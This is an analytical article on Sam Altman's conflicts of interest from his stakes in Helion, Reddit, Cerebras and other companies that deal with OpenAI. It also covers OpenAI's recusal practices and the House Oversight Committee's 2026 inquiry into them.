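OpenAI declined to invest in Helion but made an agreement giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's power by 2035, about the output of 25 Hoover Dams. Helion then cited that agreement in talks with prospective investors, the Journal reported.

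### What a $35 billion price would have done to Altman's stake

The court document valued Altman's stake in Helion at $1.7 billion, or about 31% of the company's total value of $5.4 billion. Altman agreed in court that he owned roughly a third, which is slightly more. The document may have valued some of his shares below the price implied by the $5.4 billion valuation.

At a valuation of $35 billion, the same 31% would be worth about $11 billion, a gain of more than $9 billion on paper. OpenAI's $500 million would have bought about 1.4% of Helion (0.5 ÷ 35), and the price it paid would have set the paper value of the remaining shares.

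This calculation assumes no dilution, which is the shrinking of existing holders' percentages when a company issues new shares. If Helion had raised the full $1 billion and the $35 billion included that new money, the existing shares would have been worth $34 billion, and Altman's part of them about $10.7 billion. The table applies the same method to the round Helion completed in June 2026.

| Price put on Helion | Altman's stake, ignoring dilution | Altman's stake after dilution |
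|---|---|---|
| $5.4 billion (January 2025 round) | $1.7 billion | – |
| $15.5 billion (June 2026 round, $465 million raised) | $4.9 billion | $4.7 billion |
| $35 billion (proposal that OpenAI declined, $1 billion sought) | $11.0 billion | $10.7 billion |

The table also values every share at the latest price. But investors in a private company often negotiate extra rights, such as getting their money back first if the company is sold for a low price, and older shares may not carry the same rights. A stake of nearly a third is also hard to sell, because there are few buyers for billions of dollars of shares in a fusion startup, and many would wonder why its biggest backer was selling.

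A higher valuation can be useful even when shares are hard to sell, because banks will usually lend more against them. Altman has pledged startup shares as collateral for a credit line at JPMorgan, which he uses to make other investments. It is unclear whether he has pledged any Helion shares.

### Altman leaves Helion's board

On 23 March 2026 Altman announced that he had stepped down from Helion's board because OpenAI and Helion were starting to explore working together "at significant scale". He kept his financial interest and said he would recuse himself from any deal negotiations, as Lamba reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership* (2026).

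As Helion's chairman and OpenAI's chief executive, Altman owed loyalty to both the seller and the buyer. Leaving Helion's board removed one of those duties, but he still had a financial conflict because he owned about a third of Helion.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the talks the same day, citing one unnamed source. OpenAI might secure a guaranteed share of Helion's production, initially 12.5%, with the equivalent of 5 gigawatts by 2030 and 50 gigawatts by 2035. Helion's contract with Microsoft is for 50 megawatts, a hundredth of OpenAI's figure for 2030. If the 5 gigawatts were 12.5% of Helion's output, Helion would have to produce 40 gigawatts by 2030, equal to the output of 800 plants of the size it has promised Microsoft.

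These numbers are so far from what Helion has built that they are better read as a goal than a delivery schedule. Axios' source said the talks covered only a basic framework and that many conditions still had to be met, including choosing a site.

It is not entirely clear what the companies signed. Business Today, following the Journal, wrote in April that they had struck an agreement. Altman testified in May that he knew of a second agreement from March 2026 but not its details, as one would expect if he had stayed out of it. Helion said in March that it had announced no new customers beyond Microsoft and Nucor, and its spokesperson still referred to "a potential deal" in May. The companies may well have signed a framework and left the purchase of power for later.

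### The June 2026 funding round

After OpenAI declined to invest, Helion cut its target to $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion, according to the Journal. On 4 June, Helion (2026) announced a $465 million round at a post-money valuation of $15.5 billion, led by Thrive Capital, an investment firm founded by Josh Kushner. In September, Helion added $35 million, bringing the round to $500 million, as Stiffler reported in *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty* (2026).

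If Altman neither bought nor sold shares, the June price raised the value of his stake from $1.7 billion to about $4.7 billion. Wallstreetcn's summary of the Journal's reporting values the stake at $4.1 billion or more, which would be about 26% of Helion. In October Stenlund still gave Altman's share as about a third, which would be worth about $5.2 billion. By any of these figures, the stake more than doubled on paper within six months.

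Thrive is also an investor in OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), it was among the buyers when current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025. It therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with Altman, and its price for Helion is less independent than an unconnected investor's. But Thrive was risking its investors' money, and other firms with no obvious stake in pleasing Altman, such as Lux Capital, joined the same round. Their participation is fairly good evidence that some professional investors thought Helion was worth about $15 billion.

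The June valuation is also evidence that $35 billion was too much. If OpenAI had bought its 1.4% at that price, the holding would have been worth about $220 million in June, less than half of what OpenAI would have paid. OpenAI's refusal therefore looks sensible, although a $500 million commitment from OpenAI might itself have raised the June valuation by persuading others to pay more.

The investors that Helion named in June did not include OpenAI or Altman. No purchase contract seems to have followed. Helion's *Newsroom* did not announce one in its recent entries in August, and nothing published by early December suggests that OpenAI has committed to buy a fixed amount of power or has received any.

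### How close Helion is to selling electricity

In 2026, Helion's Polaris became the first privately funded fusion machine to run on deuterium-tritium fuel, a mixture of two heavy forms of hydrogen, and heated its plasma to more than 150 million degrees Celsius. In June, the State of Washington granted Helion two licences covering radioactive materials and air emissions for Orion, the power plant it is building in the town of Malaga. The Next Web's *Helion just got the world’s first licences* (2026) called this a regulatory milestone, not a scientific one. The site's assembly and office buildings were finished by then, but earthwork for the generator building had begun only that spring.

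Helion has also lowered its public targets. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, found that the company had removed from its website a prediction that Orion would produce electricity by 2028. The site now gives 2028 as the date for "initial operations", a term Helion doesn't define. Jackie Siebens, its public affairs director, told a conference that "in no universe" would Orion reach its full 50 megawatts that year. Full power will come in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. Siebens said the contract with Microsoft requires Orion to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028, but it is unclear whether that includes supplying any electricity.

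Helion also changed its goal for Polaris, from producing "net electricity" to "demonstrating electricity from fusion". Net electricity means that a machine generates more electricity than it uses. The new goal requires only that Polaris turn some fusion energy into electricity, even if it consumes far more than it makes. Helion says the industry had not defined net electricity well and that the term caused confusion. Neuhauser points out that the term is common and that every fusion developer is aiming to produce net electricity.

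Two physicists published papers in 2026 that question Helion's approach. Timothée Nicolas concluded that a machine like Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to make up for its losses. For example, if a machine puts 100 units of electricity into each pulse and recovers 90, fusion has to supply more than 10 units of electricity for there to be any left to sell, but only a little over 2 if the machine recovers 98. Helion replies that it can recover energy much more efficiently than past estimates suggest.

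The other paper, by Karl Lackner, examines Helion's assumption that the nuclei in its fuel can stay much hotter than the electrons around them. Keeping the electrons cooler would help because hot electrons radiate energy away. Lackner found that the temperature difference probably wouldn't last in a power plant. Helion says it can produce fusion and recover the energy before the nuclei cool.

Nicolas told Neuhauser that he leans pessimistic about every fusion company, so his view may not be typical. But Helion publishes much less about its research than its competitors, which makes its answers hard for other physicists to check.

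In October the US Commerce Department signed a letter of intent to give Helion up to $175 million in return for a minority stake, as Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD, 4 şirketin çip ve kritik malzeme çalışmalarına 389 milyon dolar destek* reports. The stake would carry no votes. The letter is not a final award, and the money would pay for power semiconductors to drive the magnets in Helion's machines, not for a power plant.

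### Is it enough to step out of the final decision?

Altman testified that he did not sign the 2024 agreement and was "recused from it on both sides". He said his conflicts were fully disclosed and that he recused himself where appropriate, according to The Mendocino Voice. When Molo asked what the recusal meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms".

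Altman has a reasonable defense. OpenAI needs enormous amounts of electricity, and he testified that securing energy and computing power takes up "a huge percentage" of his time. A chief executive ought to bring possible suppliers to the board, and he knew Helion better than almost anyone. If OpenAI refused to consider any company he owned part of, it might miss good deals. He had also invested $375 million of his own money in Helion before he asked OpenAI to look at it, so he probably believed in the technology.

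But people with $1 billion at stake in an idea tend to find good reasons for it, and they may not notice they are doing it.

The recusal Altman described starts too late. Before a board votes on a supplier, someone has to choose which company to consider, explain its technology and argue that the deal is worth making. Altman did at least some of this for Helion by raising the idea and vouching for it. Directors who know little about fusion would naturally rely on the chief executive's opinion. Employees who assess the deal know that he wants it and that he can affect their careers.

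OpenAI's choice of company may matter most. Helion has rivals, and Google has agreed to buy 200 megawatts from one of them, Commonwealth Fusion Systems. Altman's early role would be much less worrying if OpenAI compared offers from several fusion companies before picking Helion. If it looked only at Helion, the directors could only accept or reject his candidate. No public evidence establishes which happened.

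Recusal from the final decision therefore addresses only part of the conflict, because Altman can still propose a deal that benefits him and argue for it. A stricter rule would let him mention Helion and disclose his stake, then require him to hand the matter to someone who could look at competitors, get an independent valuation and report directly to the board. He went part of the way in March 2026, when he promised to stay out of negotiations altogether, but OpenAI had by then been considering deals with Helion for more than three years.

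The best evidence that OpenAI's safeguards worked is that it turned down the $500 million investment that Altman, its chief executive, had proposed. But OpenAI took the right to buy 50 gigawatts, and Helion used that to attract the investors who later raised the value of Altman's stake. OpenAI may have wanted the option for its own benefit, since it seems to cost little and could be worth a lot if fusion works. Records of who proposed the power agreement and what OpenAI's energy staff advised would show how much Altman's interest influenced it.

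## Reddit, Cerebras and the other companies on the list shown in court

Helion was the largest of nine companies listed in a document that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, showed in court on 12 May. OpenAI had done business with all nine, and Altman owned or had owned part of each. The document gave the value of his holdings as of 31 December 2025, and Reuters put the total at more than $2 billion.

Reuters named all nine companies but gave values for only some of the stakes. The Analytics Drift opinion article *Sam Altman’s $2 Billion Conflict of Interest Problem Just Became Public Record* briefly describes several of the companies' dealings with OpenAI. According to iwirednews' *Memes on his phone! Sam Altmans trial testimony takes a turn* (2026), OpenAI had bought some of the companies outright.

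| Company | What it does | Altman's stake, end of 2025 | Business with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy | Nuclear fusion | $1.7 billion | Agreements on future electricity |
| Stripe | Payments and financial software | $633 million | Financial services |
| Retro Biosciences | Anti-ageing medicine | $258 million | Support from OpenAI's computing resources |
| Cerebras | AI chips and computing | $3.2 million | Computing contract first reported at $10 billion |
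| Reddit | Online discussion forums | None (sold) | Content deal worth $200 million |
| Degree, known as Lattice | Software for managing staff | Not reported | Commercial relationship, terms not reported |
| Humane | AI devices | Not reported | Commercial relationship, terms not reported |
| Software Applications | AI software | Not reported | OpenAI bought the company |
| Trialspark, now Formation Bio | Drug development with AI | Not reported | Commercial relationship, terms not reported |

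The four stakes with reported values add up to about $2.6 billion, two thirds of it in Helion. That total is the full value of Altman's shares, not just what he has gained from OpenAI's deals, and much of it would exist if OpenAI had never dealt with these companies. Stripe, for example, serves so many other businesses that it would probably be worth about the same without OpenAI.

Retro is harder to judge. Altman invested $180 million in it, according to Fortune (2024), so his stake had gained about 43% by the end of 2025 if he added nothing later. That is a good but not spectacular return for a startup. The price Retro pays for OpenAI's help matters more, but the terms don't appear to be public. The arrangement is ordinary if Retro pays what other customers pay, but if it gets computing power cheaply or free, OpenAI is subsidising a company that its chief executive partly owns.

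### Reddit: a large stake and a modest contract

Altman's connection to Reddit is older than OpenAI. He and Reddit's founders were in the first class of the Y Combinator startup programme in 2005. In 2014 he led a $50 million investment in Reddit, according to Fortune (2024), and was briefly its interim chief executive.

Reported values of Altman's Reddit stake range from $435 million to $754 million, but nearly all of them describe the same shares at different prices. Before Reddit's IPO in 2024, entities affiliated with Altman held 8.7% of the company, or about 12.2 million shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Listed as Major Reddit Shareholder in IPO Filing* (2024). Robison (2024), in *Sam Altman is set to be one of the biggest winners*, calculated that this stake would be worth $435 million if investors valued Reddit at $5 billion, though they ended up valuing it more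 highly.

| Date | How the stake was priced | Value |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 8.7% of a $5 billion company | $435 million |
| Day of Reddit's IPO, 2024 | Market price | More than $600 million |
| 16 May 2024, before the OpenAI deal became public | 12.2 million shares at $56.38 | About $687 million |
| After the announcement | Market price, up about 10% | $754 million |
| 31 December 2025 | Altman had sold | None |

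The closing price of $56.38 comes from Fortune (2024). The multiplication gives almost exactly the figure implied by *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI’s Sam Altman Rich* (Jin, Dotan and Hagey, 2024), which reported that the announcement raised the stake by $69 million, to $754 million. The article also put the stake at 7.6% of Reddit instead of 8.7%. Altman probably hadn't sold any shares by then, since Reddit had issued new ones in its IPO, which reduced every existing shareholder's percentage.

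Some of this money may belong to other people. Altman has made many of his investments through Hydrazine Capital, a firm he founded that also invests for outsiders such as Peter Thiel, according to The Information. The Reddit figures include entities connected to Altman, so his personal gain may have been smaller.

Under the deal, OpenAI got a live feed of Reddit's posts for ChatGPT and its other products. Reddit could build features on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI agreed to advertise on the site. GeekWire put the deal's value at $200 million. Altman's side owned 7.6% of Reddit, so its share of that would be about $15 million. Its gain from the stock market's reaction was more than four times as large. Reddit's shares, unlike Helion's, were trading on an exchange, so the gain was much easier to turn into cash. Reuters reported that Altman had sold by the end of 2025, but gave neither the date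 nor the price.

Altman's role in the negotiations is disputed. At the foot of its announcement, OpenAI (2024) disclosed that he was a Reddit shareholder and said the partnership "was led by OpenAI's COO and approved by its independent Board of Directors". The COO was Brad Lightcap. But at the trial, Molo accused Altman of spearheading the talks himself despite an "obvious conflict".

Altman did not deny taking part. He testified that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to participate because he knew the most about the situation. "I had other people in the room with me," he said, and the board was to approve any final terms. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

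OpenAI's announcement and Altman's testimony can both be accurate, since Lightcap may have run the negotiations while Altman joined some of them. But the announcement was the public's only official account of how OpenAI had handled the conflict, and it left out Altman's participation. Anyone who read it in 2024 would have assumed that he had stayed out of the negotiations.

Altman's presence was more awkward because the mediation was over money. Each extra dollar OpenAI agreed to pay would go to Reddit, where Altman's side had 7.6%, while he held no direct shares in OpenAI. He may well have bargained hard for OpenAI anyway. The board had a practical reason to want him there because he knew so much about Reddit, but that was partly because he had funded and run the company.

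There is better evidence that the deal made sense. Google already had a partnership with Reddit, as TechSpot noted, and OpenAI signed content deals with the Financial Times and the publisher Dotdash Meredith in the weeks before the Reddit deal. Reddit's posts were useful to AI companies whether or not Altman owned shares in it. This makes it unlikely that OpenAI invented a reason to do business with Reddit for his benefit, though it doesn't show that $200 million was the right price.

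### Cerebras: a huge contract and a small stake

Cerebras makes very large AI chips. Its flagship is 58 times the size of Nvidia's B200, a popular competitor, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The company also sells computing power from its own data centres, and in December 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of it. (Data centres are usually measured by the electricity they draw.)

Early reports cited by The American Bazaar put OpenAI's contract with Cerebras at more than $10 billion over three years, and Molo used the $10 billion figure in court. But MicroVentures, an investment platform that analysed Cerebras's IPO filing, puts the contract at more than $20 billion, with OpenAI committed to buying capacity through 2030. It is unclear whether the companies enlarged the deal or the early reports left part of it out.

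Even the lower figure is more than 3,000 times Altman's $3.2 million stake. The Reddit deal was worth about a quarter of his stake in Reddit.

The $3.2 million was already out of date when Molo raised it, because it was the stake's value on 31 December, before the contract became public in January. On 11 May, the day before Altman testified, Cerebras published its *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026), offering 30 million shares. Peers (2026) reported in *Cerebras IPO Stock Pop; Apple-OpenAI Drama* that the shares jumped when they began trading on 14 May. By late June the value of Altman's stake had risen more than sixfold since December, according to Wallstreetcn, which would make it worth roughly $20 million.

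OpenAI's contract must have helped. Cerebras had an operating loss of $145.9 million in 2025, and a customer promising to spend billions of dollars would reassure potential investors. But investors were also enthusiastic about AI companies generally that month, so the contract can't account for the whole rise. Even if it did, Altman would have gained about $17 million, a quarter of what the Reddit announcement added to the value of his side's Reddit holdings. It is hard to believe that a man worth around $4 billion would commit OpenAI to a contract of this size for that gain.

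OpenAI also stood to profit if Cerebras became more valuable, including as a result of OpenAI's own business. It lent Cerebras $1 billion and received a warrant, a right to buy shares at a set price, for about 33.4 million shares. Once the share price is above the set price, each further $10 increase adds about $334 million to the warrant's value, assuming OpenAI has met any conditions. OpenAI's announcement of the Reddit deal did not mention a similar arrangement.

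Loans and warrants like these can also make demand look stronger than it is, because OpenAI lends money to a supplier that it then pays for computing power. Molo asked Altman about "circular" deals, in which an investor funds a company that then buys the investor's products. Myrow (2026), in *Sam Altman's testimony begins in Musk trial*, pointed out that such deals are common in Silicon Valley and that Musk makes them too. That is a fair reply to Molo about Cerebras, but it does little to address the concern about Reddit, which was Altman's personal shareholding.

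### Stoke Space and Merge Labs

Molo's list left out companies that Altman had proposed as partners but had not reached a deal with. In the summer of 2025 he approached Stoke Space, a rocket company in Kent, Washington, in which he has invested through his family office. He suggested that OpenAI buy Stoke or take a controlling stake, and his pitch included building data centres in space, according to Business Today. Under one version, OpenAI would have made a series of investments, possibly totalling billions of dollars, Business Standard reported. When Altman ran Y Combinator, it also backed Stoke.

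The talks ended without a deal. All these accounts rely on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, which drew at least partly on unnamed sources, and nobody tested the story at the trial. If it is right, the conflict was more direct than at Cerebras or Reddit. A company that sells OpenAI computing power or posts has to provide them in return for the money. In a takeover, OpenAI would have bought Altman's own shares, along with everyone else's, and he could have received cash for them.

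OpenAI had some reason to be interested, since AI needs enormous amounts of power and Altman has long been fascinated by the idea of data centres in orbit. But Arbiterz's *Sam Altman’s Private Investments Spark Conflict of Interest Concerns* reports that some executives doubted the technology or the economics would work. OpenAI didn't go ahead, just as it didn't provide the $500 million that Altman wanted for Helion.

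Arbiterz also lists Merge Labs among Altman's holdings. The company is developing brain-computer interfaces, devices that connect the brain directly to a computer. OpenAI has reportedly invested in Merge too. Such an investment raises the same problem as the Helion proposal. Its seriousness depends on the size of Altman's stake and on whether unconnected investors agreed to the same price.

### Greg Brockman's stakes

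When an executive recuses himself, the decision should pass to somebody without a stake in it. At OpenAI a natural choice would be Greg Brockman, the president, but he has invested in some of the same companies as Altman. He testified on 4 May that he owned shares in Cerebras and Helion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Co-Founder Has $30 Billion Stake, Deep Ties to Altman* (2026). He had held the Cerebras shares at times when OpenAI was discussing whether to buy the company. He has also invested in CoreWeave, which also has a major partnership with OpenAI, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*.

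Brockman also has a financial tie to Altman himself. In 2017 Altman gave him a percentage of his family office, the firm that manages Altman's investments. The share was then worth $10 million and was part of Brockman's early pay at OpenAI. Altman mentioned the arrangement to Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, and Birchall warned Musk by email that Brockman might now have "a greater allegiance to Sam". Musk forwarded the email to Brockman with two question marks.

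Musk therefore knew about the arrangement in 2017, so it is a poor example of something hidden from him. It is still relevant to OpenAI's later decisions, because Brockman's share of the family office gives him a reason to want Altman's investments to do well, including ones Brockman has never bought himself. When Brockman was asked in court whether he was loyal to Altman, he answered, "I don't know I would say it quite like that."

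Brockman could profit from a deal that hurts OpenAI, even though his stake in the company was worth nearly $30 billion. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, he owns about 3.5% of it. If OpenAI wasted $500 million on a bad investment, his share of the loss would be about $18 million. He would still gain overall if the same investment raised the value of his other holdings by more than that. The sizes of his Helion and Cerebras stakes don't seem to be public, so an outsider can't work out whether he would gain or lose overall from a particular deal.

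Brockman, like Altman, abstained from the board's vote on Helion. But if both of OpenAI's top executives have to step aside, the decision falls to directors or to employees who report to those executives. Directors are more independent than those employees but usually know less about the business.

### The Wall Street Journal's count

In late June 2026 the Journal published a broader investigation of Altman's holdings. According to Wallstreetcn's summary, the Journal identified more than 80 companies he had invested in, mostly in computing, energy and medicine, and at least ten of them had made deals with OpenAI or were negotiating. The investigation appears to have used court documents, and its value for Altman's Retro stake matches the one on Molo's list.

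Altman has estimated that he and his funds have invested in more than 400 companies, according to Jin and colleagues. The 80 companies the Journal counted are perhaps a fifth of the total, and they are probably not typical, because reporters are more likely to notice a startup if it has a deal with OpenAI. Ten out of 80 therefore probably overstates how often Altman's companies end up working with OpenAI, though the total number that do could easily be higher than ten.

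"Deals or talks" is also a loose category. It could put a signed contract worth $20 billion beside a conversation that went nowhere.

The Journal's findings are strongest on what Altman owns, which of those companies have dealt with OpenAI and how the value of his stakes has changed. That OpenAI's deals caused the increases is an inference, and the evidence for it is stronger for some companies than for others. Reddit's shares rose within hours of the announcement, so the connection is hard to doubt. For Cerebras, the contract is one of several causes. Wallstreetcn claims that the partnership with Retro pushed up its valuation, but the only evidence it gives is the order of events. The article's headline describes OpenAI as Altman's personal cash machine, which the figures do not support.

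Some companies Altman has invested in could also gain from OpenAI's growth without signing a contract with it, so counting deals can understate how much he benefits. They include Apex Security, which planned to sell cybersecurity software to companies that use AI, and Exowatt, which wants to supply clean energy to data centres. This is a much weaker conflict, since every investor in AI gains in the same way. But unlike most of them, Altman can influence how fast OpenAI builds data centres.

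### OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI has published very little about how it handles these conflicts. Testimony and company statements suggest that Altman tells the board what he owns, and that an audit committee, set up after his firing in 2023, reviews possible conflicts. They also suggest that another executive is supposed to lead negotiations with a company he has invested in, and that directors without a stake approve the final terms. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, told Jin and colleagues in 2024 that Altman had "consistently followed policies and been transparent about his investments".

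Altman described a stricter practice in court, saying he was recused from any related-party transactions and let the companies' boards decide, according to Lopatto and Field's (2026) live coverage for The Verge. This doesn't fit his own account of Reddit, in which he took part in the talks and, as with Helion, counted leaving the final approval to others as recusal. The directors could reject the terms, but they couldn't know what OpenAI might have got if someone else had negotiated.

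The procedure also depends on Altman fully disclosing what he owns. Molo tried to cast doubt on whether he does by citing his 2023 testimony to the US Senate, when he told Senator John Kennedy, "I have no equity in OpenAI." Altman now acknowledges an indirect interest through Y Combinator, and Tech Brew reports that Molo suggested he had misled the Senate. That may be too harsh, since many people with a small interest through a fund would say they owned no shares in the company. But Altman once ran Y Combinator and could easily have mentioned the interest. Its size would help to show whether the omission matters.

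Altman had been general partner of OpenAI's startup fund, which gave him legal control of it, but he testified that he held the position only temporarily and never received any money from the fund. He said he took the role because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and giving it to anyone else would have had bad tax consequences.

### Would OpenAI have made these deals anyway?

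Altman's best defence is that an investor with hundreds of startups will inevitably own parts of some companies that OpenAI needs. The nine companies on the list are only about 2% of the 400 he has invested in. Y Combinator gave him early access to many startups that later became important. He invested in Reddit before OpenAI existed, so he can't have been planning to sell its posts to OpenAI.

The defence looks weaker when the companies are weighed by the value of Altman's stakes. The four stakes on Molo's list with reported values total $2.6 billion, and Reuters cites a Forbes estimate of about $4 billion for his net worth. The comparison is rough, because Forbes may value Helion differently and net worth subtracts debts. Still, it suggests that well over half of his wealth is in companies that deal with OpenAI. Most of that is in Helion, and he made his largest investment in Helion while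 running OpenAI.

OpenAI might need a payments company, a chip supplier and a source of online discussions and still pay any of them too much, so the natural-partner argument doesn't show that the prices are fair. The way to check is to look for competing offers, outsiders who accepted similar terms, and approval by people with nothing to gain.

Reddit does fairly well on this test. OpenAI announced at the time that independent directors had approved the deal, and Google's partnership shows that another buyer wanted the same material. Cerebras also does fairly well, because it had to describe the contract, the loan and the warrant in its IPO filing, so investors can study terms that OpenAI might never have published. OpenAI also had a clear motive to find an alternative to Nvidia's chips. There seems to be no public account, however, of which other suppliers OpenAI considered or who at the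 company approved the contract.

Much less is known about OpenAI's dealings with Stripe and Retro. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said what it pays or charges them, whether it considered competitors, or who approved the deals. Stripe has many other customers, so its normal prices would be a reasonable guide to whether OpenAI's terms are fair. The help Retro gets has no obvious market price, and Altman's stake in it is worth a quarter of a billion dollars, so OpenAI's main protection is the directors' review.

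## The House Oversight Committee's inquiry

In a letter of 8 May 2026, James Comer mainly asked for the documents behind the directors' reviews of Altman's deals. He wrote that the House Oversight Committee was investigating "capital from nonprofit corporations invested in startups", and whether people use such investments to "artificially inflate valuations". The inquiry formally covers nonprofits in general, but OpenAI is the only one he named.

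The letter contains no findings by the committee. Five of its nine footnotes cite the Wall Street Journal's April article, two cite a Reuters report on Greg Brockman's testimony, one cites Altman's profile on the Forbes website and the last cites a House rule. Comer also simplified what he had read. He wrote that OpenAI's board had asked Altman to step down in 2023 because the directors knew so little about his investments. Helen Toner, one of those directors, testified that the firing had no single cause.

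Comer asked for a briefing on how OpenAI identifies and prevents conflicts of interest, and for all documents and communications since 2015 about the board's audit committee and the company's conflict policies for directors and officers. He set a deadline of 22 May for both. The audit committee dates only from Altman's return in late 2023, so earlier records matter mainly for the policies. They could show, for example, what rules applied in 2022, when Altman vouched for Helion to the board.

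He did not specifically ask for the Helion agreements, a list of Altman's holdings or any valuation. OpenAI could therefore have handed over all its policies without revealing whether a deal had raised a startup's price, which was supposedly the subject of the inquiry. The audit committee's communications would be more useful, because they might include its reviews of particular deals.

Some news outlets misreported the letter. Comer asked for a briefing from the "chief legal officer, general counsel, or other relevant officer", as Wieder reported, but The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* says he demanded that Altman testify by 22 May. A briefing is usually a private conversation with a committee's members or staff, and the person giving it doesn't normally take an oath. Comer was worried that OpenAI was boosting the value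 of companies like Helion, but Raw Story's *GOP zeroes in on Sam Altman for self-dealing* describes an inquiry into whether Altman's deals were boosting OpenAI's value.

### What the committee could do if OpenAI refused

Comer's letter was a request, not a subpoena, which is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. OpenAI could have ignored it without breaking the law. The House rule Comer cited lets the committee investigate "any matter" at "any time", but it doesn't require anyone to answer.

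The committee would have needed a subpoena to force an answer. A House committee can vote to issue one or let its chair issue it, and many committees have given their chairs that power, according to Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025). If the recipient refuses to comply, only the full House can authorise enforcement.

Garvey (2021), a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service, described two ways Congress can enforce a subpoena. It can refer the person to the executive branch, which decides whether to prosecute them criminally, or it can ask a court to declare that the person must comply. Congress has rarely done either. But Comer's committee took a step toward enforcement in January 2026, when it took up resolutions to hold Bill and Hillary Clinton in contempt of Congress for refusing to comply with subpoenas, according to POPVOX.

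OpenAI also had reason to be careful if it cooperated, because the executive branch has pursued people and companies for allegedly misleading Congress even when they answered questions voluntarily.

The committee cannot fine Altman, remove him from his job or rule that he engaged in self-dealing. The Supreme Court has long held that Congress may investigate to help it make laws, but not to punish people. That is probably why Comer mentioned "potential legislative actions" on conflicts of interest and on audits of nonprofits and startups. His own options were to hold a hearing, issue a report or introduce a bill, though he could also pass any evidence of wrongdoing to prosecutors or the SEC.

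### Was it charitable money?

Comer wrote that he wanted to keep "funds donated for charitable purposes" from raising the value of companies in which an executive holds an interest. None of the cases he cited is an example of this. OpenAI turned down the $500 million investment in Helion, and Brockman's startup shares and his stake in Altman's family office are private holdings. Merge Labs, a brain-computer company in which both Altman and OpenAI have reportedly invested, might have been a better example, but Comer did not mention it.

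Even if OpenAI had bought the Helion shares, it would be an exaggeration to call the money donated. Musk's $38 million was less than a tenth of what Altman wanted for Helion. The for-profit company gets its money from investors and customers, and its March 2026 funding round alone brought in commitments of more than 3,000 times Musk's donations.

If a charity owned a quarter of a supermarket chain, few people would describe the cash in the tills as charitable funds. But they might well object if one of the charity's trustees persuaded the chain to overpay for vegetables from his own farm, because the charity would bear part of the loss.

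This version of Comer's theory fits OpenAI much better. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Altman sat on the boards of both the company and the OpenAI Foundation. The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* explains that board members of a tax-exempt charity are not allowed to enrich themselves by taking a share of its earnings. Overpaying for a company that a board member owns could indirectly have a similar effect.

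At Helion's June 2026 price, the investment Altman proposed would have shown a paper loss of about $280 million. The Foundation's 26% share of that loss would have been roughly $73 million. The remaining $207 million, most of the harm, would have been an ordinary business loss for Microsoft, employees and other investors.

The theory was stronger before the restructuring, when any profits above the caps on investors' returns were to go to the nonprofit, so a wasteful deal might eventually have cost the nonprofit a larger share. OpenAI made its first agreement with Helion in that period. But by Altman's account OpenAI never bought any power from Helion, so it is hard to see how the nonprofit lost much.

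Comer didn't ask a bigger question about charitable assets, which is whether the nonprofit received fair value for what it gave up in the restructuring. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that no independent appraiser confirmed that it did. Each percentage point of OpenAI was then worth about $5 billion, so if the nonprofit should have received even 27% instead of 26%, it lost far more than it could have lost on Helion.

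Aguilar and Bracy are not neutral, as they belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations that has campaigned over the restructuring. California's attorney general approved the restructuring on condition that the Foundation keep operating as a genuine nonprofit. According to Aguilar and Bracy, his office has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, but they don't say what the investigation covers. Unlike Comer, the attorney general could take OpenAI to court if it misused charitable assets.

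### What happened after the deadline

There seems to be no public record that OpenAI answered Comer, gave the briefing or produced any documents by early December 2026. The committee has not announced a subpoena, hearing or report on the subject. Its *Letters* page lists ten letters sent between 15 May and 4 June, none of them to OpenAI. On 22 May, the day of OpenAI's deadline, the committee wrote to the prediction-market companies Kalshi and Polymarket.

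OpenAI may have briefed committee staff privately in May, as companies often do, so this silence doesn't prove that it ignored the letter. Comer may also have lost interest after Musk lost his case on 18 May. He has only until early January 2027 to return to the inquiry, which will lapse when this Congress ends unless the next committee takes it up.

A later exchange is better documented. In August, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, sent OpenAI 23 questions about cybersecurity incidents involving its models and asked for answers by 24 August (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI replied on 31 August. Two days later, Casar (2026) wrote back that the response was "insufficient" because the company had not released the logs he had asked for.

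OpenAI answers some letters from Congress, but it decides how much to reveal. Casar could do little about that because his party was in the minority. House Democrats also wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath, but Stanciuc reported that only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could make that happen. As chair, Comer had much more power than Casar, but he doesn't appear to have used it.

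### Were Republicans helping Musk?

The timing of Comer's letter made some people suspicious. He wrote it in the middle of Musk's trial, and the committee posted it the day before Altman testified. *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO* reports that Comer had also supported Musk's work in 2025 at the Department of Government Efficiency, which included targeting nonprofits accused of fraud. According to the same article, Musk's critics say more broadly that he and other rivals are trying to turn regulators and the public against OpenAI so that they can keep up with it. On this view, the ten Republican attorneys general who wrote to the SEC on 12 May were also helping Musk.

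The evidence for this is circumstantial. Nothing published shows that Musk asked Comer or the attorneys general to write. The Journal's April article gave them their own reason to do so, and the attorneys general also had state pension funds to consider. Altman, like Musk, is an ally of President Trump. He gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund and has generally supported Republican efforts to write AI rules that suit the industry. A Republican who only wanted to please the president would have had no obvious reason to challenge Altman.

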